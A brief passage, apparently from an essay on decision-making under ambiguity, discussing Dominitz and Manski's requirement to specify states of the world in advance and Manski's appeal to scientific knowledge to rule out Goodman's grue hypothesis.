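Dominitz and Manski therefore require the decision maker to specify the possible states of the world in advance. Manski would use scientific knowledge to exclude theories. In his view, someone who knows how color depends on light, and who assumes that physical properties are stable, can reasonably dismiss Goodman's grue hypothesis. A floor on posterior probability could exclude theories instead, but its height would again depend on how many bits it takes to express the truth in the chosen language.
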